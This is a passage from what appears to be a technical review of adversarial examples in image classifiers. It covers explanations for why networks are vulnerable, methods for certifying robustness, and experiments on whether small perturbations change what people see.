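Results from trained networks are also hard to reconcile with a universal limit on robustness. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, ordinary networks have almost no accuracy under attack, while the best adversarially trained network has 75% accuracy. A bound that applies equally to both cannot explain this gap, although geometry might account for some of the remaining errors.

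### Networks with random weights

Other theorems concern particular kinds of networks rather than particular kinds of data. Earlier work proved that fully connected networks with random weights have adversarial examples very close to their inputs. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) extended this result to convolutional networks, which have long been used for images.

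Their theorem covers untrained networks that sort inputs into two classes and have weights drawn from a normal distribution. The number of layers must be fixed, and layers must not widen too much from one to the next. The activation function must be smooth, which excludes ReLU but allows smooth versions of it. For any fixed input whose values are at most 1 in absolute value, a single gradient step of constant length changes the network's answer with at least 95% probability.

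If most of the N input values are well away from zero, the input's length is of order √N, so the perturbation's length is of order 1/√N relative to the input's. For N = 150,528, 1/√N is about 0.26%. The actual ratio is this figure times a constant that depends on the depth and the non-linear function. A perturbation of smaller order would not work even against a random linear classifier.

The proof sketch combines three properties. With high probability, the network's output at the input is at most a constant a in absolute value, and the gradient there has length at least C. Within a distance 2a/C, the gradient also changes by at most C/3, so its length stays at or above 2C/3. Following the gradient for a distance 2a/C therefore moves the output by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the output's sign flips and the predicted class changes.

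The gradient is therefore nearly constant around the input in these random networks, as Goodfellow and colleagues supposed, but Sotoudeh and Thakur found large changes in trained ones. The theorem shows that networks can be vulnerable before training, and that convolution does not prevent this. It cannot explain why ordinary training leaves networks vulnerable. Nor can it explain why perturbations transfer between networks, because there is no reason to expect two networks with independent random weights to share sensitive directions.

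### Predictive features that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute adversarial examples to the images. They define a feature as any number computed from an image. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average remains positive after an attacker applies the worst allowed perturbation to each image. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. Any useful feature can improve accuracy, so networks trained for accuracy learn both kinds, and an attacker can reverse the correlation between the non-robust features and the label.

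The weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial problem are of this kind. Ilyas and colleagues studied a related problem with two normally distributed classes and proved that adversarial training makes the classifier's variance estimates larger than the data's actual variances. This mainly reduces the classifier's reliance on features that vary little within each class.

The account predicts that removing non-robust features from the training images will make ordinary training produce a robust network. To test this on CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues first trained a network with PGD. For each training image, they then took a different, randomly chosen image and altered it over 1,000 gradient steps until the robust network's last hidden layer responded to it much as it did to the original. They gave the altered image the original's label. Features that the robust network uses should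 now match the label, and any others should come from the random starting image and say nothing about it. Finally, they trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on the standard test set:

| Training images and method | Clean | ℓ2 budget 0.25 | ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original images, PGD training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
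| Images matched to the robust network, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Images matched to an ordinary network, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The new network was trained without adversarial examples, yet it kept 48.2% accuracy at the smaller budget. The control in the last row rules out the procedure itself as the source of this robustness. However, the images came from a robust network, so the new network may partly have copied that network. Ilyas and colleagues accept that the method resembles distillation, but they got the same results when the new network had a different architecture.

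Their other experiment kept only the non-robust features:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. For each training image, choose a target class, either at random or by moving every class to the next one in the list.
3. Use PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 to perturb the image towards the target class.
4. Label the perturbed image with the target class, so that a picture of a dog may now have the label "frog".
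5. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on unperturbed images with their correct labels.

To a person, nearly every label in the new training set is wrong. If perturbations were meaningless quirks of one network, the new network would learn nothing useful from them. It did much better than that, both on CIFAR-10 and on a version of ImageNet with nine broad groups of animals:

| Labels in the training set | CIFAR-10 | Nine-group ImageNet |
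|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the most informative version, shown in the last row, every training image visibly shows one class but is labeled as the next, so a network that relied on visible content would assign each test image to the next class. The CIFAR-10 network did so for only 16.2% of images and gave the correct answer for 43.7%. When Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations on a robust network instead, 65.5% of answers followed the shifted labels and 5.8% were correct.

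Published replies narrowed the claim. Gabriel Goh pointed out that perturbing an image towards a random target can also make its robust features match the target slightly, and found that this effect explains a small amount of the accuracy with random labels. It cannot explain the result with shifted labels, where relying on robust features would lead to wrong answers. Goh also noted that the formal definition allows odd cases. For example, a robust feature mixed with a useless one can count as a useful non-robust feature. Ilyas and colleagues replied that networks could not have learned from such mixtures in their experiments. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial perturbations that do not transfer between networks, and a network trained on them did not learn to classify normal images. Some perturbations therefore seem to be specific to one network. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this,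 and claimed only that non-robust features are one sufficient cause.

### What separately trained networks share

Non-robust features can directly explain why perturbations transfer between networks. If the features are in the images, networks trained on different samples of similar images will learn many of the same ones, and a perturbation that reverses them will fool all of these networks. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' finding that perturbations transferred between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST.

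Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by training five architectures on the images with shifted labels, which had been perturbed using a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also the ones that the ResNet-50's perturbations fooled most often after normal training. Nakkiran's result fits the idea, since his perturbations did not transfer and networks learned nothing from them.

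The shared part of a perturbation is sometimes meaningful to people. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) attacked 200 ImageNet pictures on 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies of each picture per network, and averaged the 2,700 perturbations for each picture. The averages showed recognisable outlines, such as the shape of a shark. People who saw only the magnified perturbation picked the right class out of 20 in 80.7% of cases. In these untargeted attacks, the outline was usually a negative of the object in the picture, so adding it reduced the object's contrast.

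Averaging also made the perturbations more effective. With every pixel value changed by 0.02, they lowered the average accuracy of four other networks from 81.8% to 13.2%. Perturbations from ResNet-50 alone lowered it only to 63.3%, even though ResNet-50 was one of the four. When Menn and colleagues kept only the part of the averaged perturbation inside the object's outline, accuracy was between 32% and 37%, depending on the attack. With only the background part, it was between 61% and 69%.

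These results don't fully fit the description of non-robust features as incomprehensible to people. Averaging keeps what many networks have in common, including the visible shape of the object. The perturbation from any one network may still consist mostly of patterns that people cannot interpret.

### Features that share dimensions

A different account concerns how networks store features. A layer with 500 neurons can represent more than 500 features if it gives each one a direction in a 500-dimensional space and lets the directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. Let feature i have direction vᵢ and strength aᵢ. When the network reads feature j, it gets

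aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the other features and represents interference. Ordinary images activate few features at a time, so the sum stays small. An attacker can activate many at once. If feature j has an overlap of 0.05 with each of 100 others, and the attacker activates each of those by 0.1, they add only 0.005 apiece but 0.5 in total.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in toy models that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. The rarer each feature is in the data, the more features the model packs in. They trained 30 models, varying how rare the features were, and attacked them with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. Models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, except for a dip in vulnerability where features were arranged in pairs pointing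 in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In one comparison, average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary model as in the robust one.

In these toy models, superposition and robustness each affect the other. The amount of superposition doesn't fully explain robustness, because adversarially trained models were often more robust than their level of superposition would suggest. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of the features also matters.

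Gorton and Lewis also studied a realistic network, using ResNet18 models trained on ImageNet with different ℓ2 budgets. Nobody can count the features in such a network directly, so they used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to reconstruct a layer's activity from a small selection of learned features. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activity of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, though the evidence is indirect. In the last stage, PGD images activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images, while FGSM images activated hardly more than clean ones.

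The ResNet18 experiment tests only whether adversarial training affects the proxy for superposition. Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition in a real network and measure the effect on robustness, so they could not estimate how much of the network's vulnerability comes from interference.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, showed that interference between features can be enough to make a network vulnerable. Their small networks had to name the class with the most evidence in the input. When the networks had as many hidden dimensions as classes, 1,000 attacks at each limit on perturbation size found no adversarial examples, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and the perturbations found by PGD were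 close to those predicted from the overlaps between features, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means the same direction).

These networks also suggest another explanation for why attacks transfer. When inputs for different classes varied independently, networks trained from different random starts arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs for neighbouring classes tended to occur together, the networks arranged their features almost identically, and 98% transferred. For attacks to transfer, the networks therefore had to arrange their features similarly as well as share a task.

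Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the output. An attack that turns a truck into a car also shifts the scores of other classes, such as horse and ship, and overlaps in the final layer should predict these side effects. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 with two dimensions but only 0.16 with ten, one for each class. The two-dimensional network was also much less accurate on clean images (58.7% versus 89.3%). Heavy weight decay had a similar effect without a narrow layer, raising the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Overlaps in the final layer thus shape attacks on compressed networks but explain little about networks with enough room for their classes. Stevinson and colleagues call superposition sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

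### When adversarial training reduces superposition

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that adversarial training does not reduce superposition everywhere, although it should if superposition is the main cause of vulnerability. They used sparse autoencoders to measure each feature's share pᵢ of a layer's total activity, and defined the effective number of features as e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. Ten equally active features count as 10. If one has 91% of the activity and the other nine have 1% each, they count as about 1.6.

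After PGD training, the effective number of features up to doubled in networks distinguishing two classes, but fell by up to 60% in those distinguishing ten. Single-layer networks with eight hidden units lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in early layers and rose up to fourfold in deep layers. Narrowing the network to a quarter of its width removed the gain in the deep layers.

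Bereska and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on how demanding the task is relative to the network's capacity. A network with spare capacity can add features that help it resist attacks, but a network without it has to drop some features. This could explain why their results differ from those of Gorton and Lewis, whose ResNet18 had to learn ImageNet's thousand classes, although the two groups also measured superposition differently. Because a network can become more robust while storing more features per neuron, the number of features alone is a poor guide to robustness. Bereska and colleagues say that the causal link between superposition and robustness has not yet been established.

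Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposed that when adversarial training reduces superposition, it does so by making the network abandon its non-robust features, which leaves fewer to store. The experiment used the same kind of toy model as Gorton and Lewis, with 30 strong features multiplied by 6 and 70 weak ones multiplied by 0.2. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of feature rarity tested, while the ordinary model kept all 100 features at two of those levels.

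The data make the match almost inevitable, so it is less impressive than it looks. When each feature is active a tenth of the time, the perturbation budget is nearly five times the largest value a weak feature can take. The model's loss is the squared error, so dropping a weak feature also increases it about 900 times less than dropping a strong one. Elimadi chose the four levels from the range where adversarial training reliably drops more features, and calls the division into strong and weak features an approximation. The mechanism is plausible, but no one has shown it in a trained image classifier, and it does not cover the networks in which Bereska and colleagues saw features increase.

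### Compatible accounts and a deciding test

Non-robust features and superposition can each make a network vulnerable without the other. In the classification problem of Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier with a single score is vulnerable because it relies on many weak features, with no superposition involved. In Stevinson and colleagues' small networks, the vulnerability disappears once there are enough dimensions, so the cause is interference and not the data. A real network could easily have both weaknesses. Random-network theorems are compatible with either account, since they describe networks before training. Excessive linearity and a geometric limit on all classifiers are the explanations that fit the evidence worst.

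Non-robust features are currently the better-supported explanation for image classifiers, because the evidence for them comes from networks of realistic size, while the two-way causal evidence for superposition comes from toy models with 20 hidden units. However, Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations in the experiment with wrong labels might instead activate interfering combinations of ordinary, useful features, which a new network could learn from.

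To separate the two accounts, researchers would need to reduce interference in a full-sized classifier without adversarial training, while keeping its training images and clean accuracy the same. The smallest successful perturbations should become much larger if interference is the main cause, but stay about the same size if non-robust features are, because the network would still rely on the same fragile patterns. As a further check, researchers could repeat the experiment with wrong labels, using perturbations computed on the low-interference network. If the patterns are in the data, a new network trained on the perturbed images should still learn to classify normal images.

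## Mathematical guarantees against small perturbations

Even if one attack fails, a stronger one might succeed. A certificate rules this out for a given image by proving that no perturbation up to a stated size, in a stated norm, changes the model's answer.

### What a certificate proves

Each certificate covers one image, one norm and one size, and a certificate in one norm may guarantee little in another. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) describes a CIFAR-10 network, BRONet, that is correct and certified on 70.6% of test images for ℓ2 perturbations of up to 36/255. Under an attack with the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, its accuracy was 21.0%. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 size of 1.74, about twelve times the certified size, so it can fall outside the certificate. An ℓ2 perturbation of 36/255, spread evenly over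 a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by only about two-thirds of a step on the scale from 0 to 255.

A certificate also does not prove that the answer is right. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a model that is confidently wrong about an image can have a valid certificate that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of labelled test images that a model both classifies correctly and has a certificate for. The true robust accuracy lies between this figure and the accuracy under attack.

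A network can be hard to fool and still impossible to certify in practice. A linear classifier, by contrast, is easy to certify because a simple formula gives the distance from an input to the decision boundary, but the certificate covers only tiny perturbations if the input is close to that boundary.

### Lipschitz bounds

If a network's scores have Lipschitz constant L in the ℓ2 norm, a perturbation δ moves the list of scores by a distance of at most L‖δ‖₂. The gap between two scores can then shrink by at most √2·L‖δ‖₂, which happens when one falls and the other rises by the same amount. If the top score leads the next by a margin M, no perturbation smaller than

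R = M / (√2·L)

can change the answer. With L = 1 and top scores of 5 and 3, R is 2/1.41, or about 1.41. Once L is known, a single run of the network gives the certificate.

A useful L is hard to find. If each of a network's 56 layers can stretch a distance by a factor of at most 1.5, multiplying these bounds gives 1.5⁵⁶, or about 7 billion, so a margin of 10 would certify a radius of about one billionth. Like the AlexNet bounds of 2014, this product is far too pessimistic, because the network could reach it only if all the layers stretched the same direction.

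Even the exact Lipschitz constant L would not give an ordinary network a large certified radius. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin of a standard 56-layer network around a CIFAR-10 image. The margin was 10.2 at the image but fell to zero at a distance of about 0.07, so no valid certified radius around that image could exceed about 0.07. A network designed to have L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same image.

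In these networks, every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the product is at most 1 at any depth. Most designs use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length and so keep the bound tight. Developers can add a penalty that pushes the weights towards orthogonality, or compute the weights with a formula that always returns an orthogonal matrix. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) instead adjust orthogonal matrices directly, with training steps that keep them orthogonal apart from small errors, which they correct regularly. They also replace convolutions with shifts of some features to neighbouring positions, and ReLU with a function that takes the absolute value of some inputs. These changes let them train networks with up to two billion weights.

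Training must also produce wide margins, since a network with L = 1 and tiny margins can be certified only against tiny perturbations. A common method subtracts √2·ε from the correct class's score before computing the loss, so that score must exceed the others by at least that much. Transformers are harder to certify because standard attention, their central operation, has no finite Lipschitz constant. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

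The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and programs can contain mistakes. Brau and colleagues describe a published certifier whose flaws let it certify a model on 98.42% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. A common method for estimating how much a matrix can stretch a vector also approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early underestimates L and makes the certified radius too large.

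### Bound propagation and convex relaxation

For each image, bound propagation computes the range of values that each neuron can take while the image varies within the perturbation budget. Suppose a neuron computes z = x₁ − 2x₂ from the inputs x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, and each input can change by up to 0.1. At the original inputs, z is 0.1. Changing x₁ can move z by up to 0.1 and changing x₂ by up to 0.2, so z lies between −0.2 and 0.4. After ReLU, the output lies between 0 and 0.4.

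The next layer starts from these output ranges, and the process repeats through to the final scores. If the correct class scores higher than every other class even in the worst case the ranges allow, the image has a certificate.

Intervals are quick to compute but loose, because they don't capture how neurons depend on each other. If the next layer subtracts the neuron's output from an identical copy, the result is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.4 to 0.4. Such errors build up from layer to layer.

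Convex relaxation reduces them by keeping part of the relationship between the ReLU's input z and its output h. In the example, h is at least 0, at least z, and at most ⅔(z + 0.2), the straight line between the ReLU's outputs at the two ends of the range. When z is 0.1, h is therefore at most 0.2, compared with 0.4 using the interval alone. The three inequalities enclose a triangle with one-sixth the area of the interval's box.

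A verifier can remove the remaining error at this neuron by treating z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0 as separate cases, since the ReLU is linear in each. But n such neurons can produce 2ⁿ cases, so researchers limit the time spent on each image. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) allowed 1,000 seconds per image, and verifying the networks from one training method on CIFAR-10 took 1,311 hours. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours without changing which networks performed best.

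Verification works much better if developers train the network for it. In certified training, they compute the loss from the worst scores that the bounds allow. This gives an upper bound on the inner maximum in Mądry and colleagues' min-max problem, for which PGD gives a lower bound. Surprisingly, training with loose intervals produces better networks than training with tighter relaxations. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites earlier work that attributes this to tighter relaxations making the loss less continuous and harder to minimise. Training on intervals alone greatly reduces clean accuracy, so the leading methods combine the interval loss with the loss on PGD examples, and a verifier then proves robustness after training.

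### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided analysing the network at all. Their method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, runs an ordinary classifier on each copy, and returns the most common answer. Let pA be the probability of the most common class and pB that of the runner-up. The majority answer then stays the same under every perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

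R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The proof uses the fact that adding δ to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so each class's share of the copies cannot change much. With two classes, the top class's share falls fastest when the classifier's decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to δ. In the example, that boundary would be 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the image. Moving the cloud by 0.64 puts its centre on the boundary, and the top class's share drops from 90% to 50%. The argument assumes nothing about the classifier, so it applies to a network of any size. Cohen and colleagues also proved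 that no larger radius can be guaranteed from these probabilities alone.

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of the image to pick the likely top class and another 100,000 to find a value that pA almost certainly exceeds. They then set pB to 1 minus that value. Their method gives no answer if the value is one half or less. The chance of a false certificate is at most 0.1% per image. Certification took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses 10,000 copies for the second step on CIFAR-10. Using fewer copies lowers the largest radius the method can certify. When every copy gets the same answer, that radius is about 3.2σ with 10,000 copies and 3.8σ with 100,000.

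Hu and colleagues object that even a 0.1% error rate is too high for security-critical uses, and that most tests have covered 1,000 images or fewer because they require so much computation. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), for example, certified 250 ImageNet images.

More noise allows larger radii but obscures more of the image. Cohen and colleagues reached 67% clean accuracy on ImageNet with σ = 0.25 but 44% with σ = 1, even though they had trained the networks on noisy images. Later versions improve the results by using a diffusion model to clean each noisy copy before classifying it. But according to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), the diffusion model can misestimate heavy noise and produce images unlike those the classifier was trained on.

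Smoothing is much weaker against ℓ∞ perturbations because Gaussian noise certifies an ℓ2 ball. The corners of an ℓ∞ box of size ε are ε√d from the image, where d is the number of values in the image. To cover the usual boxes, R would have to be 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 6.1 on ImageNet. The radius of 0.64 from the example covers an ℓ∞ budget of only about 3/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.4/255 on ImageNet. Even so, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) states that the best ℓ∞ certificates smoothing can offer come from this conversion from ℓ2.

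Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise. Averaging each block of 4 × 4 pixels reduces the noise to a quarter, so σ can grow in proportion to √d when the extra pixels only add resolution. This keeps the ℓ∞ radius from shrinking but does not make it large. With 100,000 copies, an ℓ2 radius of 6.1 requires σ to be at least 1.6, well above the level that reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet to 44%.

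### Certified and attack-tested accuracy

De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, measured both kinds of accuracy on the same networks. The method trains a network for certification while also teaching it to imitate the internal features of a PGD-trained network of the same seven-layer design:

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
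|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | certified | 81.6% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | certified | 55.2% | 36.4% | 35.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64, 1/255 | certified | 28.6% | 18.4% | 14.1% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64, 1/255 | PGD | 40.3% | 25.3% | 0.0% |

The certified figures for the PGD-trained networks come from the first 500 test images, because verifying these networks is slow. A network trained for certification scored 5.6% on the same 500 ImageNet images, so the difference in certified accuracy between the last two rows is larger than it would be if both networks had been tested on the same images.

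The 0.0% means only that the verifier could not prove that the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network has any robustness at 8/255. The network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere up to 41.6%, and it is probably near the top of that range, since years of stronger attacks have lowered the accuracy of similar networks by only a few points.

At 8/255, the best attack-tested network on CIFAR-10 reaches 75.0% accuracy, about 40 points more than De Palma's certified 35.1%. Little of this gap comes from loose proofs, because the certified network's accuracy under AutoAttack is only 36.4%. Training the same design with PGD instead raises accuracy under attack by about five points. The other 33 points are the difference between that small PGD-trained network and the best network, a large vision transformer trained on generated images. Certified methods have not yet benefited as much from scale at this budget.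 *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) reached a certified 40.39% with SortNet, a network with a Lipschitz bound in the ℓ∞ norm. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) raised this only to 41.78% with the help of generated images, though that is still well above De Palma's result.

Kaulen and colleagues likewise found that progress in interval-based training has stalled for perturbations of size 8/255. When they tuned four methods with equal care, the oldest was still competitive with the newest. They also found that researchers commonly use the test images to choose training settings, which inflates published scores.

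Certified accuracy is higher under the small ℓ2 budgets usually used to test Lipschitz-bounded networks. With generated training images, LipNeXt has 92.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and certified accuracies of 81.7% at 36/255, 68.6% at 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255 (about 0.42). The PGD-trained network in Ilyas and colleagues' 2019 experiments kept 70.9% accuracy under attack at the larger budget of 0.5. On full ImageNet, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 41.2% at 36/255 but only 22.4% at a radius of 1. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier had already reached 37% at that radius in 2019, though this was measured on a sample of 500 images and each certificate had a small chance of being wrong.

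## Whether a small perturbation is really imperceptible

Robustness benchmarks assume that a perturbation within the budget leaves the correct label unchanged. Much of the literature also assumes that people would not see the perturbation. Experiments with people only partly support these assumptions.

### Noticing a perturbation

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people to judge whether photographs of birds contained a perturbation. Each person saw ten photographs, resized to 224 × 224 pixels, in five versions: the original and perturbations of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. People almost always missed the smallest perturbation. They detected 4/255, the usual ImageNet budget, more than half the time, and 8/255 more than 80% of the time. The participants had seen examples beforehand and were looking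 for perturbations, so casual viewers would probably notice fewer.

People can notice that a picture of a sparrow looks grainy and still recognise the sparrow. Testing whether a perturbation can change people's answers therefore takes a different kind of experiment from testing whether they notice it.

### Brief and unlimited viewing

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) computed perturbations against ten ImageNet networks at once. They gave each network an extra first layer that blurred the picture much as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. The perturbations changed pixel values by 32 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is enough to see on a screen. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns that cut short further visual processing. They chose between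 two classes, such as cat and dog.

For comparison, some pictures carried their perturbation upside down, which kept its size and texture but hardly affected networks. With cats and dogs, 22 of 35 people were less accurate when the perturbation was upright than when it was upside down. The same was true of 23 of 32 people with broccoli and cabbage, and 16 of 24 with spiders and snakes. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as cat and dog for a picture of an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". They picked the attacker's class more often than chance, so the perturbations did more than degrade the picture. However, people with no time limit generally still recognised the original class.

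In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues removed the time limit and used smaller perturbations, from 2 to 16 on the pixel scale. In one experiment, participants saw two copies of the same picture, each perturbed towards a different wrong class. For example, they might be asked which copy of an omelette picture looked more like a cat. At the smallest perturbation size, 52% of their choices matched the perturbation, against 50% for guessing. A network not used to compute the perturbations made the matching choice 85.3% of the time.

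The effect is statistically clear with 389 participants, but it is slight. The picture's obvious content didn't help participants choose, which made the effect easier to detect. When people simply classified single pictures, they made relatively few errors, even at a perturbation size of 16.

Forced choices can also exaggerate how much people and networks agree. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reported that people could reliably predict the labels networks gave to many kinds of adversarial image, including patterns resembling television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) attributed much of this agreement to educated guesses based on features such as colour. Agreement dropped to near chance once the experimenters controlled the choice of images and answer options.

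### Perturbations computed on robust networks

Perturbations from adversarially trained networks affect people far more than those from ordinary networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used PGD to perturb ImageNet pictures against an ordinary ResNet-50 and against versions trained to resist ℓ2 attacks. In all, 119 people viewed pictures for 200 milliseconds each and chose among nine kinds of animal.

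Perturbations with an ℓ2 size of 30 from a network trained with a budget of 3 moved about 90% of people's answers away from the original class, while perturbations of the same size from the ordinary network had very little effect. When the attack targeted a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference to how often people abandoned the original class.

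A likely reason is that an attacker can fool an ordinary network through patterns people ignore, so the most efficient perturbation looks like noise. Adversarial training makes the network much less sensitive to those patterns, so the attacker has to add or remove features that people also use, such as the outline of an ear.

The perturbations were small by some standards but large by others. Gaziv and colleagues estimate that people's answers withstand random noise of size 30, and that two ImageNet pictures are typically about 130 apart. But 30 is ten times the limit used to train the network. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 picture, it changes each value by about 20/255, five times the customary ℓ∞ limit. The experiment is good evidence that resistance to random noise does not protect people from chosen perturbations, but it provides little evidence about whether a perturbation of 4/255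 can change what they see.

### Invalid images in the standard test

Bartoldson and colleagues tested people at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. They took the 2,629 test images that their record-setting network misclassified under AutoAttack and had three people label the perturbed versions, then the originals. GPT-4 also labelled the perturbed versions.

The resulting estimate of human accuracy, 90.46%, covers all 10,000 test images, but the participants saw only 2,629 of them. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would classify the other 7,371 correctly because the network had. The estimate implies an average accuracy of about 64% on the images people saw, while GPT-4 scored 44%.

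An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labellers classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 were invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed their labelled class. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. For instance, one picture of a horse now looked like a different animal. The rest didn't clearly show any class.

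A perfect score on this benchmark would therefore be a bad sign, because a classifier would have to keep giving the original label, such as "horse", to images in which people no longer see one. If 727 images in 10,000 are invalid, a classifier that agreed with people would score roughly 93%. Leaving those images out raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. The remaining 1,902 errors are on images that still show their original class, so invalid images account for only about 28% of the network's errors.

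These numbers are rough. All three participants belonged to the research team. Their accuracy on the unperturbed originals was also below 90%, so they made some of their mistakes because the pictures are hard to recognise at 32 × 32 pixels. The network had misclassified about 630 of the 2,629 pictures before any attack. AutoAttack searched for perturbations that fool the network, so the result does not measure how people would fare against an attack designed for them. The close match with the scaling laws' predicted ceiling of about 90% may be partly luck.

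The finding is plausible because it fits the experiments of Gaziv and colleagues. Fort observed something similar about "Ensemble everything everywhere", where successful perturbations within 8/255 "not infrequently" changed what people saw too. Training can also produce invalid images. In an example from Bartoldson and colleagues, ten steps of PGD, the attack they trained with, turned a horse into something between a horse and a dog, which adversarial training would still label "horse".

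### Robust networks and human categories

If attacks on robust networks also fool people, these networks may have learned to process images as people do. Several studies suggest they have. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) reports that when pictures were altered in ways that left a network's response nearly unchanged, people recognised them better if the network was robust. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) draws a similar conclusion from scans of brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes.

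Another experiment shows a limit to this. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched for pictures on which two of four leading robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed. One classifier might confidently label a picture a lion while another confidently labeled it a race car. They searched the outputs of an image generator, so the pictures contained object-like shapes instead of noise. Sixty people then chose between the two labels with no time limit, giving ten judgments for each of the 1,008 pictures.

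Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another network. The majority view of the other participants matched a person's choices at least 85% of the time. Two classifiers that always disagree must average 50% between them, whatever people answer, so the chance-level average is less striking than it looks. One of the four could still have scored far above the others, but none did. Reznik and colleagues calculate that a classifier matching human judgment would have reached about 86%.

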